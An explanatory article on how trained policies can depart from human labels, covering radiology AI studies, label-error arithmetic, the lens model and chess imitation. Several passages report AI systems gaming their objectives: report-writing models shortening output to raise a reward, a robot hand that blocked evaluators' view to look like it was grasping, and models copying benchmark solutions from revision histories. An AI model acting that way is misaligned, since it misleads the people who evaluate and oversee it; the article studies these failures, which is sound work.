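# When a trained policy disagrees with its labels: telling improvement from drift

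## What it means for a policy to disagree with its labels

In machine learning, a policy is a learned rule that maps a situation to an action or an answer. Examples include a program that reads X-rays, one that plays Go, and the language model behind a chatbot. Most policies learn at least partly from people, who supply the answers they would give or the actions they would take. After training, a policy will sometimes give a different answer from the person's. The policy's answer may correct a human mistake or be a mistake that training produced, and a score for agreement with people does not distinguish the two. Work on this problem comes from machine learning, the psychology of judgment and the statistics of medical tests.

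Rib fractures, for example, are hard to see on a plain chest X-ray, and radiologists miss many of them. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a program for detecting them in the emergency department of a Taipei hospital. The team developed the program on 2,079 X-rays on which an emergency physician had drawn boxes around the fractures. For three months in 2023, they ran it alongside the hospital's normal work without showing the doctors its output. In 1,357 cases the program marked a fracture where the radiologist had reported none. The team compared eleven of these with a CT scan from the same visit, which confirmed a fracture in seven. In the other four, the program had marked the edge of a shoulder blade, a bra clasp, the marker on a chest tube and some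 image noise. The team picked the eleven by hand, partly because a scan was available, so the proportion confirmed can't be used to estimate how many of the other 1,346 were real fractures.

The physician's boxes and the radiologists' reports are both labels. A label is a human's answer for a case, which engineers use to train or score a policy. The person who gives the answer is the labeler. When the labels are actions performed in sequence, such as a Go player's moves, they are called demonstrations, and the labeler is called a demonstrator. The target is what the labels are supposed to capture, here whether a rib is broken. A departure, or disputed case, is a case where the policy's answer differs from the label. The agreement rate, which most papers report as accuracy, is the share of cases where the two match, and it was 92.8% in Taipei.

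A policy can also learn from reward. It tries answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For chatbots, the usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides this method into three steps: collect people's evaluations of a model's outputs, fit a reward model that imitates those evaluations, and adjust the policy until its outputs score well with the reward model. The base policy is the policy before reward training, and it usually imitates labels.

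The true objective is the measure of success that people care about, whether or not anyone can compute it. An emergency department wants patients with broken ribs to get the right treatment. No training program can compute that, so engineers use a proxy reward, a signal that approximates it. The gap between the two depends on the task. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, they matched because its makers wanted it to win and rewarded it for winning.

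### Four kinds of departure

Sometimes the label is wrong and the policy is right, as with the seven confirmed fractures in Taipei. Missed fractures are common enough in some parts of the body to be counted. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, radiologists missed 15 of 197 hip fractures in which the bone had cracked without shifting, and the software missed two. Other wrong labels are clerical errors. Huang and colleagues used a text-matching program to turn free-text reports into labels. When two physicians checked a sample, they found that three of the 95 reports the program had labeled fracture-free did describe a fracture.

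Often both answers are equally good. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes software that disagreed with the written report on 5,289 of 25,104 X-rays. An outside radiologist went through all of the disagreements and found 47 where the report had left out something that mattered clinically. Many of the rest were software errors, but some were differences of wording. In a sample of the disputed reports, about 18% used summary phrases such as "congestion" where the software expected separate findings. Neither side is mistaken there. (The reviewer spent about three seconds per case on average, so 47 may be an undercount.)

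The bra clasp mistake is an ordinary error, the sort that comes from too little data or skill. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) shows another, an ankle X-ray on which commercial software marked a harmless extra bone as a fracture. Such mistakes can happen even if nothing in the training favored them, and more examples of clasps and extra bones would probably make them rarer.

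But reward training can favor an error. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) started with a policy that had learned to write chest X-ray reports by imitating radiologists. They then trained copies of it on four different rewards, each a formula for comparing a draft with the radiologist's report. One of these, RadGraph-F1, measures the overlap in medical terms and the relations between them. Training on it raised the RadGraph-F1 score from 19.0 to 20.1 and shortened the average report from 207 characters to 93. The other six measures all got worse, including a score for naming the right findings, which fell from 49.0 to 34.1. Training on a composite reward called RadCliQ improved all seven measures.

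The short reports look like reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward while doing worse on the true objective than the base policy. The measures can't confirm this, because all seven compare the draft with what a radiologist wrote, and none directly tests whether the diagnosis got worse. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra, 2026) describes a failure that is easier to recognize by eye. A model rewarded only for locating the right regions of the chest drew good boxes but repeated identical findings across different regions. The paper also reports that a reward for correct findings, used alone, did worse than no reward on four of five scores. However, it prints the same five figures for a different configuration, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.

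Comparing the trained policy with the base policy helps to tell errors caused by the reward from ordinary ones. If the base policy makes the same mistake on the same X-ray, reward training did not introduce it. If the mistake appears only after reward training, the reward may have caused it, and this is more likely when copies trained on other rewards do not share the problem, as in the RadGraph-F1 case. A policy can also go wrong with a sound reward if it learns a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training (goal misgeneralization).

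### One policy, several answers

A single policy can produce all four kinds of disagreement. The Taipei program caught missed fractures and marked a bra clasp within the same three months. A report-writing model trained on RadGraph-F1 could catch a fracture that the radiologist missed, describe an enlarged heart in different but equally good words, mistake a tube marker for a break, and leave out some fluid on the lung because shorter reports score better. So whether the policy is better than its labels depends on which cases we mean.

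The counts from Gurabi and colleagues make this concrete. Before radiologists at their hospital had access to the software, the two disagreed on 182 of 1,174 readings. In 63 of these only the software found a real fracture, and in 71 only the radiologist did. In the remaining 48, one side saw a fracture that was not there. The software was right on 1,065 readings in total and the radiologists on 1,085. If exactly one side is right in each dispute, it follows that the software won 81 of them and lost 101. So it was slightly worse than the labels overall, and yet a hospital that discarded every departure would have thrown away 63 real fractures. (One specialist rereading the X-rays decided who was right, without CT, so the counts carry that person's errors too.)

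A model can also outperform experts on average and still be unsafe. The trade site MobiHealthNews reported on a hip-fracture model that outperformed five radiologists, but a further audit found mistakes that would prevent safe use. A good average does little to make up for failures on patients whom any doctor would have diagnosed correctly.

Improvement means departures from the labels that, taken together, raise performance on the true objective above that of the labels. Drift means departures that result from training for reward and lower performance on that objective. A policy may show improvement on one kind of case and drift on another, and its overall result depends on how common each kind is and how serious each mistake is. Reward training can also correct many of the errors of a policy that imitates people and still leave it performing worse than those people, so a policy that beats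 the base policy does not necessarily beat the labels.

### Labels as evidence and labels as definition

So far the target has been a fact, such as whether a rib is broken, and the label has been evidence about that fact, which can be wrong. Other labels define the target. If the owners of a forum want to know whether its readers find a remark rude, the readers' answers are the target, and no other evidence could show that they are wrong.

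Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the difference into a statistical model. For a question of fact, the label that person $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ is, on an underlying scale,

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true answer, $\beta_j$ the effect of the item's difficulty, $\rho_i$ the person's standing habits and $\sigma_{ijt}$ a momentary lapse. Everything after $\mu_j$ is error. For questions of interpretation, they replace the single truth with a personal one, $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is the person's own stable reading of the item. In their example, two people each judge the remark "You're being ridiculous" twice. One calls it offensive both times, the other calls it inoffensive both times, and neither has made a mistake.

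A policy that disagrees with a person's considered label is wrong about that person's judgment. It may still be right about most readers, so the target has to specify whose judgment counts. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two preference datasets of the kind used to train chatbots. More than 30% of examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Yet major public datasets of this type keep one label per example, either from a single person or from a merged vote.

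The reverse mistake is to treat evidence as the definition. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand trained by evaluators who judged its grasp from flat images. The hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, which looked like grasping. It would have succeeded if the goal had been the evaluators' approval, but the goal was to grasp the object.

To tell which sort of label a dataset holds, Chew and colleagues propose having people judge the validity of one another's labels, then estimating how much of the variation in those judgments comes from the items and how much from particular people and pairs of people. If some items confuse everybody and people otherwise behave alike, a single shared truth is plausible. If certain pairs keep endorsing each other's labels, the labels probably reflect several stable readings. The test is useful but not conclusive on its own, because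 an expert and a novice would also disagree about fractures in a stable way, and a group of doctors who all missed the same fracture would appear to be right. Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, goes further and assumes that no true target exists as a universally accessible object. For a broken rib, making that assumption seems to mean giving up a check that a CT scan can provide.

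Translation quality is harder to place. The German *muss nicht* means "need not", but a hurried translator may well write "must not". Suppose the reference translation of a medicine leaflet makes this mistake and tells patients that they must not take a tablet with food. A policy that writes "need not" has corrected its label, however many raters prefer the reference. But the intended readers' ratings do define how brisk or friendly the leaflet should sound, so a policy that departs from those ratings on tone has missed the target.

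A single quality score from one to five for a translation mixes accuracy of meaning with style, so a policy's departure from it is hard to interpret. Splitting the score helps, because someone who knows both languages can check the meaning against the original, and readers can rate the style. The split will not be clean for a poem or a joke, where the meaning can be read in several ways. Chew and colleagues expect most labeling tasks to fall between their two pure types.

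### Labels that the labeler would take back

Even a defining label can be wrong by the labeler's own standards. In another example from Chew and colleagues, a person who considers sarcasm offensive misses it in "Whatever you say, boss" and marks the remark as inoffensive. That person would retract the label if someone pointed out the sarcasm, so a policy that marked the remark as offensive would be applying the labeler's standards correctly despite disagreeing with the label.

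Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, measured how often people withdraw labels in this way. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second was true, false or undecided given the first, writing a reason for each label. At least a month later, each annotator reviewed all 1,933 labels and reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. They upheld 88.6% of their own. One item paired a statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator had marked the claim false, presumably reading the low price as the only price, and later rejected that label even though two of the other three accepted it.

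The annotators had given 878 labels, counting each different label once per item, and 129 of these were no longer defended by anyone who had chosen them. Real variation remained after those labels were removed, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item, down from about 1.76. The annotators saw everyone's reasons before judging, so some withdrawals may be due more to a colleague's argument than to a mistake they noticed themselves.

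The choice of standard changes which labels in these data count as errors. In a reanalysis, Chew and colleagues found that the odds of a label departing from the consensus were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, but the odds of an annotator rejecting their own label were about a third lower. Part of the ninefold difference results from the method, because they identified ambiguous items from the labels themselves. Still, someone who trusted the consensus would have treated as mistakes many labels that the annotators stood by when shown the counterarguments a month later.

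If the recorded labels are the only standard, every disagreement with them counts as an error, including the seven confirmed rib fractures. Calling a disagreement an improvement therefore requires another standard. One option is to get new judgments of the disputed cases, either from better-placed judges or from the same labelers on reflection. Another is to wait for outcomes, such as how the patient fares. Some tasks also allow a direct check, such as a CT scan of the rib or the final count in a game of Go.

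## What agreement with imperfect labels can and cannot show

The agreement rate and an estimate of how often the labels are wrong are enough to set limits on how accurate a policy can be, without further evidence such as a CT scan or a second opinion. The limits are wide, and where the policy's accuracy falls between them depends on whether the policy or the label is right in the cases where they disagree.

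### The arithmetic for yes-or-no labels

Suppose a question has two possible answers, such as whether a rib is broken. Let $A$ be the agreement rate, $e$ the share of cases with a wrong label, and $x$ the share of cases where the label is wrong and the policy disagrees with it. The policy must be right in the cases counted by $x$, because there are only two answers.

Since the policy corrects $x$ of the $e$ wrong labels, both are wrong in $e - x$ of all cases. They agree there, which leaves $A - (e - x)$ where they agree and are both right. Adding the cases where only the policy is right gives

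$$\text{true accuracy} = A - (e - x) + x = A - e + 2x$$

The hospital counts from Gurabi and colleagues fit this formula. The software and the radiologists agreed on 992 readings, the radiologists were wrong on 89, and the software was right in 81 of the disagreements. So the software was right on 992 − 89 + (2 × 81) = 1,065 readings.

We can count the agreement rate $A$ and estimate the label error rate $e$ by auditing a random sample. But $x$, the share of cases where the policy is right and the label is wrong, stays unknown until someone checks the cases where they disagree. It must lie between 0 and the smaller of $e$ and $1 - A$. If $A = 0.86$ and $e = 0.10$, the policy's true accuracy can lie anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96. The labels are 90% accurate, so the policy could be much worse than its labels or clearly better.

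The policy is more accurate than its labels exactly when $A - e + 2x > 1 - e$, which simplifies to $x > (1 - A)/2$. Since $1 - A$ is the share of disputed cases, this means the policy must be right in more than half of them. The condition doesn't depend on the label error rate $e$, so re-testing a random sample of disputed cases can show whether the policy is more accurate even when $e$ is unknown.

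Suppose that a policy is right 95% of the time, the labels are right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that a wrong label makes the policy no more likely to be wrong. In 1,000 cases we would expect:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy right | 855 | 95 |
| Policy wrong | 45 | 5 |

The policy agrees with the labels in 860 of the 1,000 cases. Someone who took the labels as the truth would report an accuracy of 86% and count the other 140 cases as errors, even though the policy corrects the label in 95 of them. A second policy that copied every label would score 100%, 14 points higher than the first, but its true accuracy would be 90%, five points lower.

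### Agreement that is too high

A perfect policy agrees with the labels only where the labels are right, so its agreement rate is $1 - e$, or 90% in the example. If a policy agrees with 94% of the labels, at least 4% of all labels must be wrong ones it agrees with, because only 90% are right. Its true accuracy is then at most 96%, and each further point of agreement lowers that maximum by one point.

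Coincidence doesn't explain such a score. If the errors are independent and the labels are right more often than not, the expected agreement never passes $1 - e$. A policy above this ceiling has learned some of the labelers' errors, either from its training labels or from the test answers themselves. (There are two exceptions. A small test set can push a score over the ceiling by luck, and some cases may fool people and software alike.)

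A policy that scores below the ceiling may still have learned to match faulty labels. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark, a fixed set of problems used to compare models. It has 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, and automated tests serve as the labels by accepting or rejecting each solution. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 16% of the benchmark even if every other task is sound, which puts the ceiling near 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning when the project had introduced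 it.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for the same sign in reward models. They ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged items where stronger models matched the label less often than weaker ones, which suggests a wrong label. On flagged items that involve choosing the best of several answers, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the label 78% of the time, while its peers agreed 38% of the time. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to them. Land and Bikel could not check because the developers had not released the training data.

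### More than two answers

When a question has three or more possible answers, the policy and the label can differ and both be wrong. Let $w$ be the share of cases where this happens, and let $x$ now be only the share where the policy is right and the label is wrong. True accuracy becomes $A - e + 2x + w$. The policy is more accurate than its labels if it is right in more disagreements than the label is, which no longer requires being right in half of them. Out of 200 disagreements, the policy could be right in 80, the label in 60, and neither in the other 60. The ceiling stays at $1 - e$.

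*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves that the agreement rate underestimates true accuracy if, on the cases with wrong labels, the policy gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. For yes-or-no questions, this means that the policy corrects more than half of the wrong labels, so that $2x$ exceeds $e$ in the formula above.

They also derive a maximum for the labelers' average accuracy. If one labeler being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, two labelers agree at least as often as the product of their accuracies. The labelers' average accuracy therefore can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, including each labeler's perfect agreement with themselves. If both conditions hold, a policy whose agreement rate is above that maximum must be more accurate than the average labeler.

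On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a 2020 language model agreed with five annotators' combined labels 91.9% of the time, above the annotators' maximum of 90.4%. On a five-way rating of sentiment, the best model reached 59.1%, below the maximum of 79.0%, so the method was inconclusive.

The condition on the policy rules out much of what we want to detect. A policy that copies every label corrects none of them, yet it scores 100% and would easily pass. Xu and colleagues checked the condition on pictures of colored shapes, where they knew the right answers, and it held. But those models learned from computer-generated pictures, apparently without seeing the annotators' answers, so they could not have picked up the annotators' habits. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers to check the conditions. This check matters most for a policy trained on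 the same labelers' work.

### Random and systematic label errors

For ranking policies, the pattern of label errors can matter more than their number. Suppose each yes-or-no label has the same chance $e$ of being wrong, whatever the case and whatever the policy answers. The policy then agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured score} = (1 - e)\,p + e\,(1 - p) = e + (1 - 2e)\,p$$

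Here $p$ is the true accuracy. With 10% of labels wrong, policies that are right 95% and 90% of the time score 86% and 82%. Both scores are below the true accuracy, and the gap shrinks from five points to four, so telling the policies apart takes more test cases. The better policy still scores higher on average as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Anyone who knows $e$ can also solve the formula for $p$.

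Systematic label errors can make the worse of two policies agree with the labels more often. Suppose labelers missed hairline fractures on 100 of 1,000 X-rays and made no other mistakes. One policy finds all 100 fractures and errs on 50 of the other images, so it is right on 950 images and agrees with the labels on 850. A second policy has learned to ignore hairline fractures, as the labelers do, and errs on 20 of the other images. It is right on only 880 images but agrees with the labels on 980, so its agreement rate is 13 points higher. If the 100 wrong labels had fallen at random, the first policy would have agreed with about 86% of the labels and the second with about 80%, which ranks them correctly.

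A wrong label can distort the comparison only if the two policies answer that case differently, because otherwise it moves both scores equally. *K2P* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that the measured gap can differ from the true one by at most twice the share of cases where the label is wrong and the policies differ. In the X-ray example that share is 10%, and the gap is off by the maximum of 20 percentage points. Someone choosing between two policies can therefore limit label checks to the cases where the policies differ.

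Label errors can also be independent of the policy's errors but more common for one answer than the other. *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) shows how this affects sensitivity, the share of real cases that a medical test detects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a fracture, and the reference test finds 90 of them but wrongly reports a fracture in 45 of the 900 healthy patients. A perfect new test would confirm only 90 of the reference's 135 positives, so its measured sensitivity would be 67%. When the errors are independent, an imperfect reference can only lower the measured sensitivity of a useful test. If the two tests tend to make the same mistakes, the measured sensitivity is higher than it would be with independent errors, and possibly higher than the true value. Tests that catch severe cases and miss mild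 ones tend to make the same mistakes, and a policy trained on a doctor's labels may well make the same mistakes as the doctor.

### Errors in real test labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong, on average, across ten widely used datasets. Software flagged labels to which a trained model assigned a low probability. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed only a sample. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the estimated error rate was about 6%. It rose to nearly 20% after experts found problems in 16% of a sample of unflagged photographs. However, in more than half of those problem cases, the given label fit the photograph and so did another one.

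Removing the label errors left the ranking of 34 models on ImageNet largely unchanged. But on the 1,428 images where workers had agreed on a new label, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large model, fell from first under the old labels to 29th under the new ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models reproduce more of the systematic label errors. Part of the reversal may come from how they selected the images, since they used predictions from ResNet-50, a model related to ResNet-18, to flag the images and suggest new labels. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second.

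Newer benchmarks are harder to label, and some recent audits report far higher error rates. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, studied tests of turning a question into a database query. With software suggesting errors and human experts deciding, their team found faults in 52.8% of 498 examples from one benchmark and 62.8% of 121 from another. In one example, a query about pupils in grades 1 to 12 also counted the kindergarten. (Their totals include ambiguous questions as well as wrong answers.)

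They then corrected a random sample of 100 questions and retested 16 systems. Some systems moved as many as nine places, and one went from seventh to first as its score rose from 62% to 81%. The old and new rankings were only weakly correlated, at 0.32, where 1 means an identical order. A hundred questions are too few to establish the true order of 16 systems, but the old order clearly depended on the faulty labels.

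In other cases, correcting a test changes models' scores but not their ranking. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic problems. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not resolve the other 689. Models gained roughly 7 to 12 points on the full text-only test, and 30 to 40 points on items with a corrected question or answer. The seven models with published scores kept their order, apart from a tie that the revision broke. Some of the gain may come from the method, because AI models helped find faults and propose repairs, although human experts made the final decisions.

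Flaws in a test can also raise scores. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for its flawed programming benchmark, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 27.4% of the new benchmark's 731 tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. The top score had already reached 80.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had also dropped the benchmark, because some models copied solutions from the projects' revision histories.

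Most of these audits first checked labels that models disagreed with, so the share of flagged labels that prove wrong can't be used as an estimate of $e$. A flagged label may also be correct. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an automated check of about 1,000 cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models had agreed on an answer that differed from the label. The check upheld the label in 65.4% of cases and found it wrong in 23.8%.

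Land and Bikel's results need similar care, because some of the labels they flagged may be right. They flagged 5% of items overall, but 32% in the hardest chat portion of the RM-Bench benchmark. Its makers paired a short correct answer with a longer one containing planted factual errors, and labeled the short one better. Strong models often preferred the longer answer, and the judge that called many of those labels wrong was itself a strong model.

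The number of labels counted as wrong also depends on how strict the judging is. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot replies. A single AI arbitrator confirmed 191 as errors, at least two of three arbitrators agreed on 118, and all three agreed on 38.

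## How a learner beats its labelers by averaging out their noise

A policy can make fewer mistakes than the people it imitates, even if it learns only from their judgments. A tired radiologist may call an X-ray normal that she would have flagged the day before, and a colleague will make a mistake on a different one. A policy fitted to thousands of such judgments mostly learns what they have in common, because errors in different directions cancel out. Psychologists worked this out half a century ago with much simpler models.

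### A model of one judge

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalyzed data from 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. They based their ratings on each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as psychotic or neurotic, and Goldberg used those diagnoses to judge accuracy. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, choosing the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses in the fitting, so each model is a policy that imitates a single labeler.

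Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average psychologist scored .28 and the average model .31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. When he fitted the models to a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the other patients, they still beat their psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

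The lens model equation, which dates from 1964, explains how a copy can beat the original. It splits a judge's accuracy $r_a$ into parts:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

$R_e$ is the accuracy of the best weighted sum of the scores, so it measures how predictable the diagnosis is. $R_s$ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model of that judge, and it falls when the judge treats similar patients differently. $G$ is the correlation between the weighted sum that best fits the judge and the one that best fits the diagnoses. It is high when the judge weights the right scores. $C$ is the correlation between what those two sums leave unexplained. If it is positive, the judge has noticed something real that a weighted sum misses, such as an informative combination of two scores.

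The model's own ratings are exactly a weighted sum, so for the model $R_s$ is 1, the part with $C$ disappears, and its accuracy $r_m$ is simply $G R_e$. Subtracting the judge's accuracy gives

$$r_m - r_a = G\,R_e\,(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The part with $G$ is what the judge loses by straying from their own usual weights, and the part with $C$ is what they gain by straying for good reasons. The model wins if the loss is larger. In Goldberg's data $G$ was .68, $R_e$ was .46, $R_s$ was .77 and $C$ was .08. The psychologists therefore lost .68 × .46 × .23 = .072 and gained .08 × .89 × .64 = .046, which leaves the model ahead by about .03. That is the gap between .31 and .28. (The inputs are rounded averages over 29 people, so they reproduce the published figures only to within about .01.)

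So the psychologists' deviations from their habits were partly insight, which the model removed along with the noise. Among patients from one of the seven hospitals and clinics, losing the insight reduced accuracy more than removing the noise improved it. The psychologists scored .20 there and their models .13. $C$ was .19, and $G$ was only .24, so applying the psychologists' usual weights more consistently helped little.

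A linear model can be more accurate than the person whose judgments it was fitted to, even when the true rule is not linear. Goldberg cites an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and color, and the right answer depended on how the three combined. After long practice, one participant's judgments correlated .84 with the right answers, and a weighted sum fitted to those judgments correlated .89.

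Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, treating the psychologists as a panel. The panel scored .35, better than the typical psychologist and the typical model, but a model of the panel scored only .33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, raising $R_s$ to .89, so the model had little noise left to remove. Averaging also preserved insights that several psychologists shared, raising $C$ to .13, but the model discarded those insights. By the equation, the panel lost .036 from inconsistency and gained .052 from insight.

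### How general the gain is

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered results from 259 laboratory and field settings. People's judgments had an average accuracy of .55, and models of those people would have reached .64. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, included only tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded studies that gave the judges feedback. Across 35 studies and 52 tasks, such as forecasting share prices and predicting violence on hospital wards, the models were more accurate than the judges by an average of .07. The paper reports that the models did better in 42 of the tasks, but its table of results shows 35 gains, 11 losses and six differences that round to zero.

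The gain was larger when researchers could check the judgment against an objective outcome (.08) than when the standard was another person's opinion (.03). Kaufmann and Wittmann had not expected this, because people usually get clearer feedback about objective outcomes and so should have less to gain from a model. But only four tasks used an opinion as the standard, and their confidence interval runs from −.19 to .25, so the difference may be due to chance. It is also unclear whether novices or experts gain more. Novices gained more in the main analysis (.12 against .03), but experts gained slightly more after corrections for measurement error and similar problems on a somewhat smaller set of tasks. The average gain also rose to .23 after those corrections.

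A model that outperforms the judge it learned from may not have distilled the judge's skill. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used records of 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a weighted sum of the seven ratings, using random nonnegative weights that were the same for every candidate. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of three datasets. The weighted sum predicted later job performance better than the psychologists' overall rating in 77% of runs on one dataset and in every run on the other two. When Yu and Kuncel drew new weights for each candidate, the correlation with performance fell by about half.

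Consistency alone therefore seems to account for much of the gain, provided someone has scored the right qualities and knows whether a high score on each is good or bad. Some of the inconsistency in these data was disagreement between people, since each dataset pooled ratings from 23 to 30 psychologists. Even so, a policy that beats its labelers may not have absorbed their expertise.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* describes the same effect among judges who decide whether to jail defendants before trial in New York City. The researchers trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from case records, with no data on how defendants behaved after release. They then simulated jailing more of the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, starting with those who had the highest predicted chance of being jailed. The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6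 percentage points more defendants and cut missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing the same number in the model's order would have cut missed court dates by 13.4%. Models trained on a single judge's cases also outperformed the judges' actual decisions, so the advantage did not come only from pooling several judges.

The noise here may come from something other than fatigue or mood. Judges see the defendant in court, and the researchers suspect that judges give too much weight to things like demeanor or eye contact. A model that has only the records can't make that mistake. It also misses anything useful in the defendant's behavior, but on balance the extra information seems to have made the judges' decisions worse.

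### Sampling and voting

Goldberg's models could average because they output a number, but a chess program has to choose a move, and two moves can't be averaged. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) examined when a model trained to imitate several experts can outperform the best of them, which they call transcendence.

They began with a proof that plain imitation is not enough. Suppose that $k$ experts contribute equally to the data on every position, and the model learns the resulting mixture $\bar{f}$ perfectly. If it then samples its moves in the learned proportions, it behaves as if it picked an expert at random each time and played that expert's move. Its expected reward $R$ is the average of theirs:

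$$R(\bar{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the model can at most equal the best expert.

The result changes if the model favors its most likely moves. Language models have a setting for this called temperature. At temperature $\tau$, the program raises each move's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely move.

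Suppose two chess players each find the right move in some position 40% of the time. Otherwise, one blunders with the queen and the other with a rook. A model trained equally on both gives the right move a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%. Sampled at temperature 1, it plays the right move 40% of the time, like either player. At temperature 0.1 it does so about 90% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero it almost always does. In effect, each player casts a vote, split according to how often they choose each move, and the right move wins because both players choose it while their blunders differ.

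The same argument applies to a single expert. If a player usually chooses the best move and sometimes picks one at random, the best move is still the most common, so a model that imitates the player but always takes the most likely move avoids the random ones. This is Goldberg's result with the most frequent choice in place of the average.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models on games from the website Lichess, limiting each model's data to players below a certain rating. The models received the moves as text, but not the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board. Each played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass that limit.

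The improvement was concentrated in a small share of positions. In 100 games by the 1000-rated model, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that different players blunder differently.

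Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because its players were too alike. Stronger groups of players did vary less in their choice of move, at least in positions common enough to compare. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models, and the diversity measure leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. The model, which is small and plays from text alone, may also have reached its own limit at around that strength. The researchers attribute the gain to the removal of errors and say there is no evidence that it came from moves a human expert couldn't have found.

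### Experts who know different things

Voting is one of several ways a model can surpass the people it imitates. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call it denoising and describe two others: selection, where the model draws on whichever expert knows the subject, and generalization, where it combines what different experts know. They studied all three with simulated experts who wrote short texts about invented people and places, so no model could know the facts beforehand.

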